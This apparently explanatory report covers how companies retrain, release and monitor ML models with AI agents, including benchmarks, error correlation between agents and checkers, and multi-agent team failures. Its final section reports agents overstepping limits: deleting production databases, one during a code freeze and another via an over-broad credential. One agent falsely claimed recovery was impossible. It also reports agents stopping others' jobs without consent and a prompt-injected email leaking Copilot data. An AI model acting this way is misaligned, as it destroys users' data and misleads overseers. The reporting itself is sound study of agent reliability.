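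Other methods estimate costs directly. *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023) introduces CARA, an algorithm that compares the cost of retraining with the cost of keeping an out-of-date model. In tests on real data, CARA was more accurate than drift-triggered retraining and retrained less often. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts how well the current model and a newly trained one would perform in later periods, and accounts for the uncertainty of those forecasts. It beat existing methods on seven datasets. It uses simple models such as linear regression because companies seldom have more than 10 or 20 earlier models to learn from.

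### DARE, a learned retraining policy

A policy can also learn by trying both retraining and waiting and recording the results. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, tested this approach in a system called DARE (Drift-Aware Retraining Engine). DARE contains no language model, though they call it an agent. Its policy fits linear equations to past results to choose between retraining and waiting.

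#### Separated components

DARE runs on recorded data and passes it through five components:

- A replay program supplies the records in time order, in batches of 200, and releases the true outcomes after a set delay.
- A monitor summarises each batch as a state, which includes measures of drift and recent performance.
- The policy reads the state and chooses to defer or to fine-tune, which means updating the existing model with new data.
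- A trainer carries out the choice and records how long it took and how well the model was doing.
- A log keeps every message in order.

The monitor outputs only states, the policy only actions, and the trainer only outcomes, and no component can alter another's records. This separation prevents information about future outcomes from leaking into the policy's decisions, which would make the policy look better than it could be in live use. It also lets researchers replace the policy and replay the same data, so any difference in the results comes from the decisions.

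#### How the policy chooses

The policy uses LinUCB, an algorithm first used to recommend news articles. For each action a, it calculates a score and takes the action with the higher one:

Score(a) = θ_a · x + α × √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the current state. The weights θ_a come from a regression on the rewards that followed action a in the past, so θ_a · x is the predicted reward for taking that action now. The matrix A_a summarises the states in which the policy has already tried the action, so the second term is large when the policy has rarely tried it in similar states. The constant α, which Valli V and Ji set to 0.25, controls how much the policy favours such rarely tried actions.

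Suppose all states look alike, in which case A_a is just one plus the number of times the policy has tried action a. It has deferred 99 times, with an expected reward of 0, and fine-tuned three times, with an expected reward of −0.05:

Score(defer) = 0 + 0.25 / √100 = 0.025

Score(fine-tune) = −0.05 + 0.25 / √4 = 0.075

The policy fine-tunes even though the expected result is worse, because three attempts are too few to rule out fine-tuning. If the expected reward is still −0.05 after 24 attempts, the score for fine-tuning falls to −0.05 + 0.25 / √25 = 0, and the policy defers.

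#### What the policy is rewarded for

After each decision, DARE calculates a reward r from the recorded outcomes:

r = Δp − w × c − λ_act × [fine-tuned] + λ_def × [deferred while drift was low]

Each square bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise.

- Δp is the change in the model's recent performance, so the policy gains when predictions improve.
- w × c is a charge for the update's running time c, with a weight w.
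- λ_act is a fixed charge for any update, however quick.
- λ_def is a bonus for waiting when the drift measure is below a threshold.

Three of the four reward terms favour waiting, so a low number of updates partly reflects how Valli V and Ji designed the reward, not only what the policy learned. They included an optional penalty for unequal performance across groups but did not use it in the main test.

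#### Results on 120,000 flights

The main test used 120,000 flight records in time order. A simple linear model predicted whether each flight would arrive more than 15 minutes late, and about 17.5% of the flights did. DARE scored the model on each batch before any update. Each update trained the model once on that batch. Valli V and Ji repeated the test with six random seeds, and the table gives the averages for the learned policy and two simpler policies.

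| Policy | Batches with an update | Total update time | Precision | Recall | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every tenth batch | 9.9% | 2.29 s | 0.131 | 0.480 | 0.172 | 0.509 |
| Drift above a threshold for three batches | 11.5% | 1.85 s | 0.117 | 0.447 | 0.155 | 0.500 |
| LinUCB | 1.6% | 0.27 s | 0.160 | 0.601 | 0.207 | 0.506 |

LinUCB made about nine updates per run and had the highest F1. It also beat a fixed schedule of one update every 64 batches, which Valli V and Ji chose to match LinUCB's update rate. They conclude that the gain came from good timing and not just from making fewer updates.

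However, the flight model was barely better than guessing under every policy. Balanced accuracy averages the shares of late and punctual flights that the model classifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. LinUCB scored 0.506, and the schedule that updated every tenth batch scored 0.509.

Its higher F1 may simply reflect more frequent predictions of delay. The table's figures imply that the model flagged roughly 59% of flights under LinUCB and 47% under the ten-batch schedule. For a model that guesses, F1 rises with the share of flights it flags. A rule that flagged every flight would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.175:

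F1 = 2 × 0.175 × 1 / (0.175 + 1) = 0.30

This F1 of 0.30 beats all three policies, but the comparison depends on how the paper averages its scores. LinUCB's precision and recall would normally give an F1 of 0.25, while the paper reports 0.207. Valli V and Ji don't explain the gap, but they probably calculated F1 for each batch and averaged the results. The same method would lower the 0.30 if delays were concentrated in certain batches.

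The averaging is unlikely to explain why LinUCB scores below a rule that flags every flight. Because all batches are the same size, that rule has an average precision of 0.175. It also finds every delay, so it beats LinUCB on both precision and recall. Its batch-averaged F1 would fall to LinUCB's level only if delays were extremely concentrated, for example if they all occurred in a quarter of the batches and about 70% of the flights in those batches were late. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that LinUCB's timing produced better predictions.

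The paper also doesn't establish that retraining helped at all. It reports zero on every measure, including balanced accuracy, for a model that never updates. A model that never predicted a delay would score 0.5 on balanced accuracy, so the zeros cannot be real results.

LinUCB cut total update time by 88.3% compared with the ten-batch schedule, but this saved only about two seconds over the whole stream. It also took 30.6% less time than the matched schedule, although both made about nine updates with the same procedure, so much of that difference may be measurement noise. A company would probably spend far more on having a person review each new version than on the computation.

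Valli V and Ji also delayed the true outcomes by up to ten batches, or 2,000 flights. LinUCB continued to request updates at the same rate, and F1 rose from 0.206 with no delay to 0.223 with the longest delay. The trainer carried out about one fewer update per run, and they attribute the rise to this. If fewer updates improved F1, the updates may not have been worth making.

#### Rewarding accuracy or F1

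The most useful finding comes from an ablation, an experiment in which Valli V and Ji changed only the measure of performance in the reward to test its effect.

| Performance measure in the reward | Updates per run | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 168.83 | 0.181 |
| F1 | 8.33 | 0.229 |

A policy rewarded for accuracy made about 20 times as many updates and ended with a worse F1. Because 82.5% of flights are on time, a model can reach that accuracy without ever predicting a delay. The paper explains that on-time flights therefore dominate a reward based on accuracy, and the policy keeps updating the model for gains that don't help it detect delays.

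The flight model's weakness matters less here because the update counts show directly how the policy behaved. A company would face the same choice if it let a language-model agent decide when to retrain and release a model. If told to keep the late-payment model accurate, the agent could favour versions that rarely flag anyone.

### Releasing a new version

Retraining produces only a candidate. The team then has to find out whether it is better than the model in use, without exposing every customer to the answer. A cautious release has four parts:

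- In a held-out test, the team scores both versions on cases that neither has trained on. These should be more recent than the training data, because the new version will also have to predict later cases.
- In a shadow run, the new version receives live inputs alongside the old one. The system records its predictions, but nobody acts on them.
- In a limited rollout (or canary release), the new version handles a small share of live cases.
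- If it does badly, a rollback returns those cases to the old version.

Held-out tests, shadow runs and limited rollouts catch different faults. A held-out test can miss a feature that the live service calculates differently, such as an average delay taken over a month instead of a year. A shadow run can expose this within hours, because the new version's predictions will differ from those in testing. Only a limited rollout shows how people respond to the predictions.

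The team can immediately measure response times, crashes and the share of invoices flagged, and a fixed rule can trigger a rollback if any of them goes outside its limits. Prediction errors take longer to measure because the team has to wait for the actual outcomes.

#### How many outcomes a comparison needs

Suppose the old version is wrong in 5% of cases, and the team wants to know if the new one is wrong in 6%. With a significance level of 5%, it will wrongly report a difference one time in 20 when there is none. With 80% power, it will detect a real rise of this size four times in five. If each version handles separate cases, the number of labelled cases per version is:

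n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.06:

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) / 0.0001 ≈ 8,100

A platform that issues 2,000 invoices a day and splits them equally between the old and new versions would reach this number in a little over eight days. It would then wait another 37 days for the last outcomes, so it could decide about 45 days after the rollout began. Sending only a tenth of the invoices to the new version would limit the harm but lengthen the eight days to about 24. A single business with 1,000 invoices a month would need more than 16 months, by which time customers may have changed their habits again.

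A team can detect a large increase in the error rate much sooner. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes only about 430 cases per version. Limited rollouts are therefore good at catching bad releases but poor at detecting small declines in quality, at least in companies with few cases.

A shadow run needs fewer outcomes because both versions predict the same cases. Suppose the new version alone is wrong in 2% of cases and the old version alone is wrong in 1%. Their error rates again differ by one percentage point, but detecting the difference takes about 2,350 labelled cases in total, compared with about 16,300 for the split rollout. The reduction is smaller if the versions disagree more often.

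Shadow results can be misleading if people act on the old version's predictions. If the old version flags an invoice, a collector may call the customer, who then pays on time. The flag then looks like a mistake, and a new version that missed the risk looks more accurate. A limited rollout avoids some of this problem because the company acts on each version's own predictions.

Checking too often also causes errors. If software tests for a difference ten times during a rollout and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false alarm rises from 5% to about 19%. An agent can easily check every hour, so the team should fix the number of checks in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks.

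Rollback has limits too. The team must keep the old model together with the code that prepares its inputs, since the old model may not work with new features. If the company retrained because customers had changed, a rollback restores a model that was already out of date. Rolling back may still be the safer choice while the team investigates.

### Tests of language-model agents

Unlike LinUCB, a language-model agent could investigate why the data drifted, notice that the accounting software had switched to cents, and write the code for a new release. But researchers have published few tests in which such an agent decides when to retrain or release a model. They have mostly tested the work surrounding those decisions.

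The prototype by Aueawatthanaphisut and Lamichhane comes close to deciding on its own when to retrain and release a model. It detected drift, retrained its model and prepared it for release, with one human approval, but it may not have used a language model to make these decisions. Few designers have prepared agents for such authority. More than 90% of the 45 data science agents in the 2025 survey by Rahman and colleagues had no explicit trust or safety mechanisms.

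Agents have become much better at building models. On MLE-bench, which uses tasks from machine learning competitions, performance rose from 17% in 2024 to about 65% in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. These tasks end when predictions are submitted, so the benchmark does not test releasing or monitoring a model.

#### MLOps-Bench

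*MLOps-Bench* (Tran, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the code that surrounds a model. The benchmark, published in October, has 212 tasks based on 31 public code repositories. A task might ask the agent to make a live service reject malformed inputs, add an alert for drift, or block the release of a model that fails a check. Hidden tests then run the changed code and are designed to reject plausible but faulty solutions, such as a release check that never blocks anything.

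The researchers used 25 tasks during development and the other 187 for the results below. The basic agent is a program that lets a model write and run code.

| Agent | Model | Tasks solved | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 31.2% | 68.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 19.4% | 52.9% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.5 | 16.9% | 47.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5% | 52.3% |
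| Basic agent | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.5% | 39.2% |
| Basic agent | GPT-5.2 | 13.4% | 31.4% |

The software around the model made a large difference. GPT-5.5 solved nearly twice as many tasks in Codex as in the basic agent, although the uncertainty ranges of the two results overlap slightly. Stronger models have appeared since, so current agents would probably do better.

The agents probably made less partial progress than Tran and colleagues infer from the gap between tasks solved and tests passed. About 57% of the tests check that existing functions still work, so an agent that changed nothing should pass them. Five of the six agents passed fewer than 57% of all tests, which suggests that they often broke working code. The errors support this reading. Failed or missing imports, which can stop a program from starting, accounted for 20% to 36% of each agent's failed tasks. For Codex, 56.8%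 of failures came from code that ran but did the wrong thing.

The coding agents did best on monitoring and on tasks that spanned several lifecycle stages. Several agents struggled with feature engineering and with serving, the code that receives requests and returns a model's predictions. The tasks are more explicit than most requests at work, because a language model wrote them from evidence in each repository. Tran and colleagues also warn that a good score does not mean an agent is ready to work without human review.

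#### OpenAI's internal figures

Estimates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, show a similar contrast between monitoring and serving. OpenAI estimated that between 1 August and 18 October its agents, working without human intervention, succeeded on 79% of research tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and on 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

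An agent that monitors a training run has to notice a problem and report it, and a person can check the report before acting. Code that serves a model has to work with the rest of the live system, and a small mistake can affect every prediction. The figures don't show how much of the gap comes from this difference, since researchers may also assign harder tasks for one kind of work than for the other.

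The agents' estimated success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

Monitoring a training run at an AI laboratory also differs from monitoring a late-payment model after release, because measurements from the run arrive within minutes, while a company may wait weeks to learn whether its model's predictions were right. A more direct test would give an agent a live model with outcomes that arrive late, let it choose whether to retrain, wait or roll back, and count the cost of every update and wrong prediction. Until such tests exist, a company can let an agent investigate drift and write the code for a new version, while a policy gate blocks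 the release until enough outcomes have arrived.

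## How errors pass between connected agents

A company may have one agent that repairs pipelines, another that cleans data and a third that retrains models, and each may do well when tested alone. Once the company connects them, each agent works from the previous one's output, so the chain can be much less reliable than the individual agents.

### Success rates across a chain

Suppose a job has eight steps, each step succeeds 95% of the time, and failures are independent. The job succeeds only if every step does:

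0.95⁸ = 0.66

A third of the jobs therefore fail. To finish 99% of jobs, each step would have to succeed 99.87% of the time.

Now add a checker after each step that catches 80% of errors, and assume that the system then fixes every error caught. The chance that a step passes on an error falls from 5% to 0.05 × 0.2 = 1%:

0.99⁸ = 0.92

Real chains can do better than this if a later step repairs an earlier error, or worse if the checker changes correct results to wrong ones. The most doubtful assumption is that the checker is no more likely to fail on cases the agent gets wrong than on others.

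### Checkers that make the same mistakes

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. Let p₁ be the agent's error rate, p₂ the checker's, and ρ the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated:

Shared error rate = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The table applies the formula to an agent that is wrong 5% of the time and a checker that is wrong 20% of the time.

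| Correlation | Errors that get through each step | Share of errors caught | Eight-step success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80% | 92% |
| 0.10 | 1.9% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 3.2% | 36% | 77% |
| 0.46 (the maximum for these error rates) | 5.0% | 0% | 66% |

Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 open-weight models to judge the same claims and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. Judging claims differs from checking a pipeline, so the 77% is only an illustration. It still shows why a company should test a checker on the agent's own mistakes, since a checker that catches 80% of randomly planted errors may catch far fewer of the agent's.

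#### The same model

A checker that runs on the same model as the agent has learned from the same training data, so it may accept the same wrong answers. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Opus 4.6, each in a fresh session, found 42.7% of the errors. One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%.

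GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Two GPT-5.4 reviews found 52% of the errors on 29 of the 30 items, compared with 57% for the mixed pair, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from another developer, did no better than Opus 4.6 reviewing its own work. An automatic matcher identified which errors each review had found, and Song did not check its results by hand.

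Using models from different developers also made little difference in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues. They trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models of the same family to 0.26 for models of different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' accuracy mattered more than whether they came from the same family.

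Better models may share more errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. Adding more checkers therefore has limited value. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine leading models provided about as much information as two independent votes.

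Some newer evidence looks more favourable. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 grade the work of other agents. On average, their errors overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. However, even a 16% overlap could be well above chance. If two graders each erred independently in 10% of cases, both would be wrong in only about 5% of the cases where at least one was.

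#### The same data

Agents can also fail together because they read the same input. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose which service to send a request to, and capacity went unused when too many chose the same one. The researchers gave each agent a number, either shared by the whole group or different for each agent. Overall, both kinds of group received the same set of numbers and, in two of the models, chose each service at nearly the same rate. Yet groups with a shared number completed markedly different amounts of work from groups with different numbers.

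A checker that reads only the table the agent has already changed may have no evidence of an error, even if it runs on a different model from the agent.

### A constructed example: from dollars to cents

In this invented example, the late-payment model relies on a feed of customer payments from an outside supplier. The supplier starts sending amounts in cents instead of dollars, but the column keeps its name and number format, so no job stops with an error.

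For example, a customer pays $1,000 of a $4,500 invoice by the due date and the rest two months later, so the invoice is late. The feed records the first payment as 100,000.

1. The monitoring agent reports outliers in the payment amounts. This is true, but the report leaves out the most useful fact, that every amount has risen by a factor of exactly 100.
2. The cleaning agent treats the outliers as typing errors and clips them to the largest normal payment, 10,000. The customer's first payment is now 10,000.
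3. The retraining agent finds no outliers. Since 10,000 is more than 4,500, the program that labels invoices has marked this one as paid in full by the due date. The new model learns that customers who pay in instalments pay on time.
4. The release test compares the model's predictions with held-out invoices. These have been through the same cleaning step and carry the same wrong labels, so the model passes.

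Each agent did something reasonable with its input. Multiplying four independent error rates would badly misestimate the chance of failure, because a single wrong assumption, that the amounts were in dollars, caused every later mistake. A second model reviewing the cleaned table would probably make the same assumption.

Comparing the feed with the bank statement would have caught the error, because the statement does not pass through the supplier or the agents. If 200 payments brought in $600,000 in a week, the feed would total 60,000,000, and the ratio of exactly 100 would make the cause clear. An ordinary program can make this comparison every night. It should use the raw feed, because clipping would reduce the total to at most 2,000,000, which is still wrong but no longer shows the factor of 100.

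Testing the four agents separately would not have helped. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because components that all work as designed can still cause accidents through their interactions.

### Errors that a correctness score hides

An error can also enter where an agent reads the output of a conventional model. *Orchestration reliability and failure modes of tool-using LLM agents* (Ajenifujah, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this in manufacturing. The agents answered questions about batches of welds, such as which of eight welds showed the most tool wear. They called software tools that loaded the data for one weld at a time and returned a trained classifier's prediction for it.

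The researchers calculated the right answers from the same classifier, so any wrong answer came from the agent. In July 2026, they ran six tasks three times each with six models. Three Claude models were each correct in all 18 attempts, o4-mini in 17, GPT-4.1 mini in 12 and GPT-4.1 in seven.

They then repeated four of the tasks and examined a complete log of every tool call. In 72 attempts there were 15 failures, and in all 15 the tools had worked correctly:

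- In ten, the agent never obtained the value that decided the answer.
- In four, it had the deciding value but still gave the wrong answer.
- In one, it made up inputs for a tool that takes none. The tool rejected seven of its eight calls with an error, and the agent named a weld anyway.

In nine of the failures, the agent loaded all eight welds before reading any results. The tools stored only the last weld loaded, so every result was for that weld, and the agent then named the first weld on the list. Most of the problem came from how the model and the tools interacted. When the team made GPT-4.1 call one tool at a time, its score rose from 25 to 60 out of 60.

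These failures call for different remedies, but a correctness score doesn't distinguish them. A program can stop a chain when a tool returns an error, but an agent that names the wrong weld passes on an ordinary-looking weld number, which a maintenance agent further along would have no reason to doubt. A high score also doesn't rule out made-up inputs, since o4-mini failed only one of its 18 original attempts but made up inputs on 87 calls in a later test with reworded questions.

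An agent could score 100% by faithfully reporting a classifier's verdicts, even if those verdicts were wrong. The classifier that judged surface condition was right only 56.8% of the time on unfamiliar conditions, so the agent would pass on a wrong verdict for about 43% of those welds.

These were single agents, and the weakest models were old by 2026. Ajenifujah and colleagues also point out that a short script could answer every question exactly. In a fixed pipeline, a script would be the better choice.

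### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known catalogue of failures in agent teams. It covers seven frameworks for building such teams and sorts the failures into 14 types, in three groups: poor design of the system and its roles, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Many teams had an agent that verified the work, but its checks were often superficial. Adding a check against the overall goal improved results by 15.6% in one test. The models studied are now old, so the types of failure are more useful than their frequencies.

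*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found two of these problems among agents that estimate probabilities. In one case, the later agents in a sequence gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence. In the other, the agents criticised each other's views until the group abandoned a correct minority view.

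#### Diffusion of responsibility

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested why this kind of checking lapses. In their main experiment, published in November, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals in their instructions were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

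No program could meet both the safety and cost requirements. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the budget allowed treatment for at most 14 of the 100 test patients, but 28 of the 100 had sepsis. The agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

In some runs, a single agent wrote a program to detect sepsis. In others, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents, with all nine running on the same model. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Claude Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6.

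Part of this pattern reversed in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, three points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing a single agent, or by testing the same team on a different task.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group feels less responsible because others could act. Agents in teams tested the complete program on real data less often than single agents did. When they noticed harm, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to someone else. On average across models, the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task was 24 points, but it shrank to four points once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program,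 discovered harm and tried to fix it.

That analysis may overstate the effect because the researchers told a language model how each run ended before it labelled the agents' behaviour, although it had to support each label with a quotation. The link was also weaker for the news recommender, where these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

#### Which remedies worked

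Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team:

- Having other agents review each coder's work did not reliably close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow coders or the manager. It did not help much even when the instructions told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system.
- A group chat helped somewhat on the sepsis task with the two most capable models.
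- Naming one coder as safety lead, with responsibility for the finished program and permission to change any file, often worked but was uneven across models.
- A written safety specification from the manager helped modestly.
- The safety lead and the specification together worked best. On the sepsis task, they brought the teams up to the single agent's level. On the news task, they brought every model within a few points of it except Opus 4.6, which remained eight points behind.

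The specification appears to have made agents' individual decisions more cautious. It did not make them test more or find more harm, so it seems to have worked differently from the safety lead.

The tests covered only Claude models and treated the single agent's balance between safety and cost as the right one. Still, the findings apply to the dollars-to-cents example, where each agent had a stage to complete and none had to check whether the payments made sense. A lead agent could do that check, but it would need broad access, which would make its own mistakes more dangerous.

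### Agents that serve different users

The coders on such a team share a goal, but the agents of a company's finance and sales departments may compete for the same computing budget or release slot. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, October 2026) compared a single coordinator that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. The study covers 77 scenarios in four simulated settings. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of those settings, with agents that could message one another.

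| Shared resource | Measure | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for running jobs | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Queue for releasing code | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | Telling the agents the priority order |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patients booked in time, with displaced patients rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% | Stricter booking instructions |

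In the budget setting, larger teams left more of the work undone. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so a company that looked only at total output might reward it.

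More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 81.0% for agents that could not but still shared patient notes and the calendar. With stricter instructions, the Opus 5 team reached 95.3%, well above the coordinator, though the coordinator might also have improved with the same instructions.

The fourth setting, in which personal assistants arranged a group order or booking, shows how information gets lost. One user had a specific request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams did. Among team runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking in at least 94%, but that agent had the message in view when it did so in only 47% to 67%. It had often acted before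 the message arrived.

The best remedy was a rule in the software that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran Opus 5's failed attempts with this rule, the agents honoured the request in 73.1% of reruns, compared with 45.5% without it. Letting only a lead agent check out made almost no difference. A data pipeline could use a similar rule to block retraining while a warning from the monitoring agent remains unread.

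### When several agents do better

Agents in a team can specialise, work at the same time and check each other's work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* measured when these advantages outweigh the drawbacks, using 260 combinations of model, team design and benchmark. It gave teams and single agents the same tools and similar amounts of computation.

The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a single agent succeeded 34.9% of the time, while a team with a coordinator succeeded 63.1% of the time, a relative gain of 80.8%. One agent studied news and regulation, another read company filings and a third assessed operations, all without having to wait for each other, and the coordinator combined their findings.

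In a planning task based on Minecraft, where each step depended on the one before, every team design did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%. One team assigned an agent to look up a recipe, another to check the available materials and a third to make the item, although only the third was necessary. Across all six benchmarks, teams averaged 0.3% worse than single agents, though results varied enormously. Teams tended to lose their advantage once a single agent could succeed on about 45% of the tasks.

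These findings suggest that several agents can help diagnose a fault if they can search logs, recent changes and data lineage separately. Cleaning the data, retraining the model and releasing it must happen in order, so dividing these steps among agents adds handoffs without saving much time.

Parallel work also makes errors harder to trace. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent sends several others to search at once. When users complained that it missed readily available information, the developers could not tell whether the cause was poor queries, a bad choice of sources or a failed tool. They found the faults only after they started recording each agent's steps in production.

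The evidence for separate checking is weaker than a widely quoted result from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* suggests. The paper reports 17.2-fold error growth in teams whose agents worked separately, with nobody comparing their answers, and 4.4-fold growth in teams with a coordinator that checked the work. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. The separate agents succeeded on 37.0% of tasks and the single agent on 46.6%, so the separate agents failed only about 1.2 times as often. Error growth did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for other differences between the teams, such as efficiency.

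Separate checking is most useful when it doesn't depend on another model's judgement. OpenAI used a large number of agents working together to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Mathematics suits large teams because a computer can verify a finished proof, regardless of how many agents contributed or how many wrong attempts they made. Most business data has no equivalent of a proof checker, but a company can often compare part of it with an outside record, such as a bank statement.

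## Destructive actions and the technical limits that contain them

A company can usually go back to the old model if an agent releases a bad one, but recovering a production database that an agent has deleted depends on factors outside the agent, such as what its account had permission to delete and whether there was a backup it could not reach.

### Reported incidents

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes three cases in which a coding agent deleted production data.

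In July 2025, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an application with the agent on Replit, a platform for writing and hosting software. The founder had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent had access to the production database and deleted its data. It then reported that a rollback was impossible, but the platform's rollback restored the data.

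In February 2026, a coding agent was migrating the cloud infrastructure of DataTalks.Club, which runs data courses. The agent ran the `destroy` command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources, with an outdated record of the project's resources. This deleted the production database and its automated snapshots. DataTalks.Club recovered the data a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally.

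In April 2026, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS was working in staging, a copy of the system used for testing. When its own access failed, it used a credential with broader permissions than the task needed and deleted the storage volume that held the production database. The company's backups were on the same volume. PocketOS's hosting provider, Railway, recovered the data from separate backups and changed its service so that deletions take effect after a delay.

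Kaya and colleagues point out that instructions did not stop the agents in any of these cases, and that a layer the agents could not access saved the data.

A fourth report probably doesn't involve an agent. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* described the loss of a finished season of the Swedish reality series *The Challenge*. Sources told the newspaper *Aftonbladet* that the production company had given an agent access to the server and that the agent had deleted the edit. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, reported that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed human error, with no AI involved. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, but the producers had to recut the season, and the premiere moved to 2027.

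Agents can also do expensive damage without deleting anything. In *Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million using Claude for menial coding task*, Morales (July 2026) reported that the task had gone 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. If Amazon had spending controls, they did not stop the work at that amount.

### Counting incidents

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events made public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record must have a source and a supporting quotation, and multiple reports of the same event count as one record.

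The registry separates realized harm, in which a real party suffered a consequence, from demonstrated capability. The Replit deletion is realized harm. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on the email. The registry counts this as demonstrated capability because nobody documented harm to a customer.

| How the event became public | Records | Realized harm |
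|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81 of these (24%) involved realized harm. This figure is a share of publicised events, not the rate at which agents cause harm. It also depends heavily on who publishes, and rises to 40% without the ten largest sources.

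The 81 events don't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent runs ended without incident. The rate would be about eight in a million if the events came from ten million runs, but about eight in a billion if they came from ten billion. The count of harmful events is also incomplete, since companies can keep their accidents private.

For the same reason, the records cannot show whether agents are becoming more dangerous. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) used stricter criteria and found 63 incidents in 2025 and 136 in the first ten months of 2026, but agent use may have grown faster than the number of incidents.

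The mix of records in the registry also makes kinds of agent harder to compare. Realized harm makes up 8% of records for assistants and 54% for fully autonomous systems. But vulnerability disclosures and research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, account for 76 of the 83 assistant records and 26 of the 59 records for autonomous systems.

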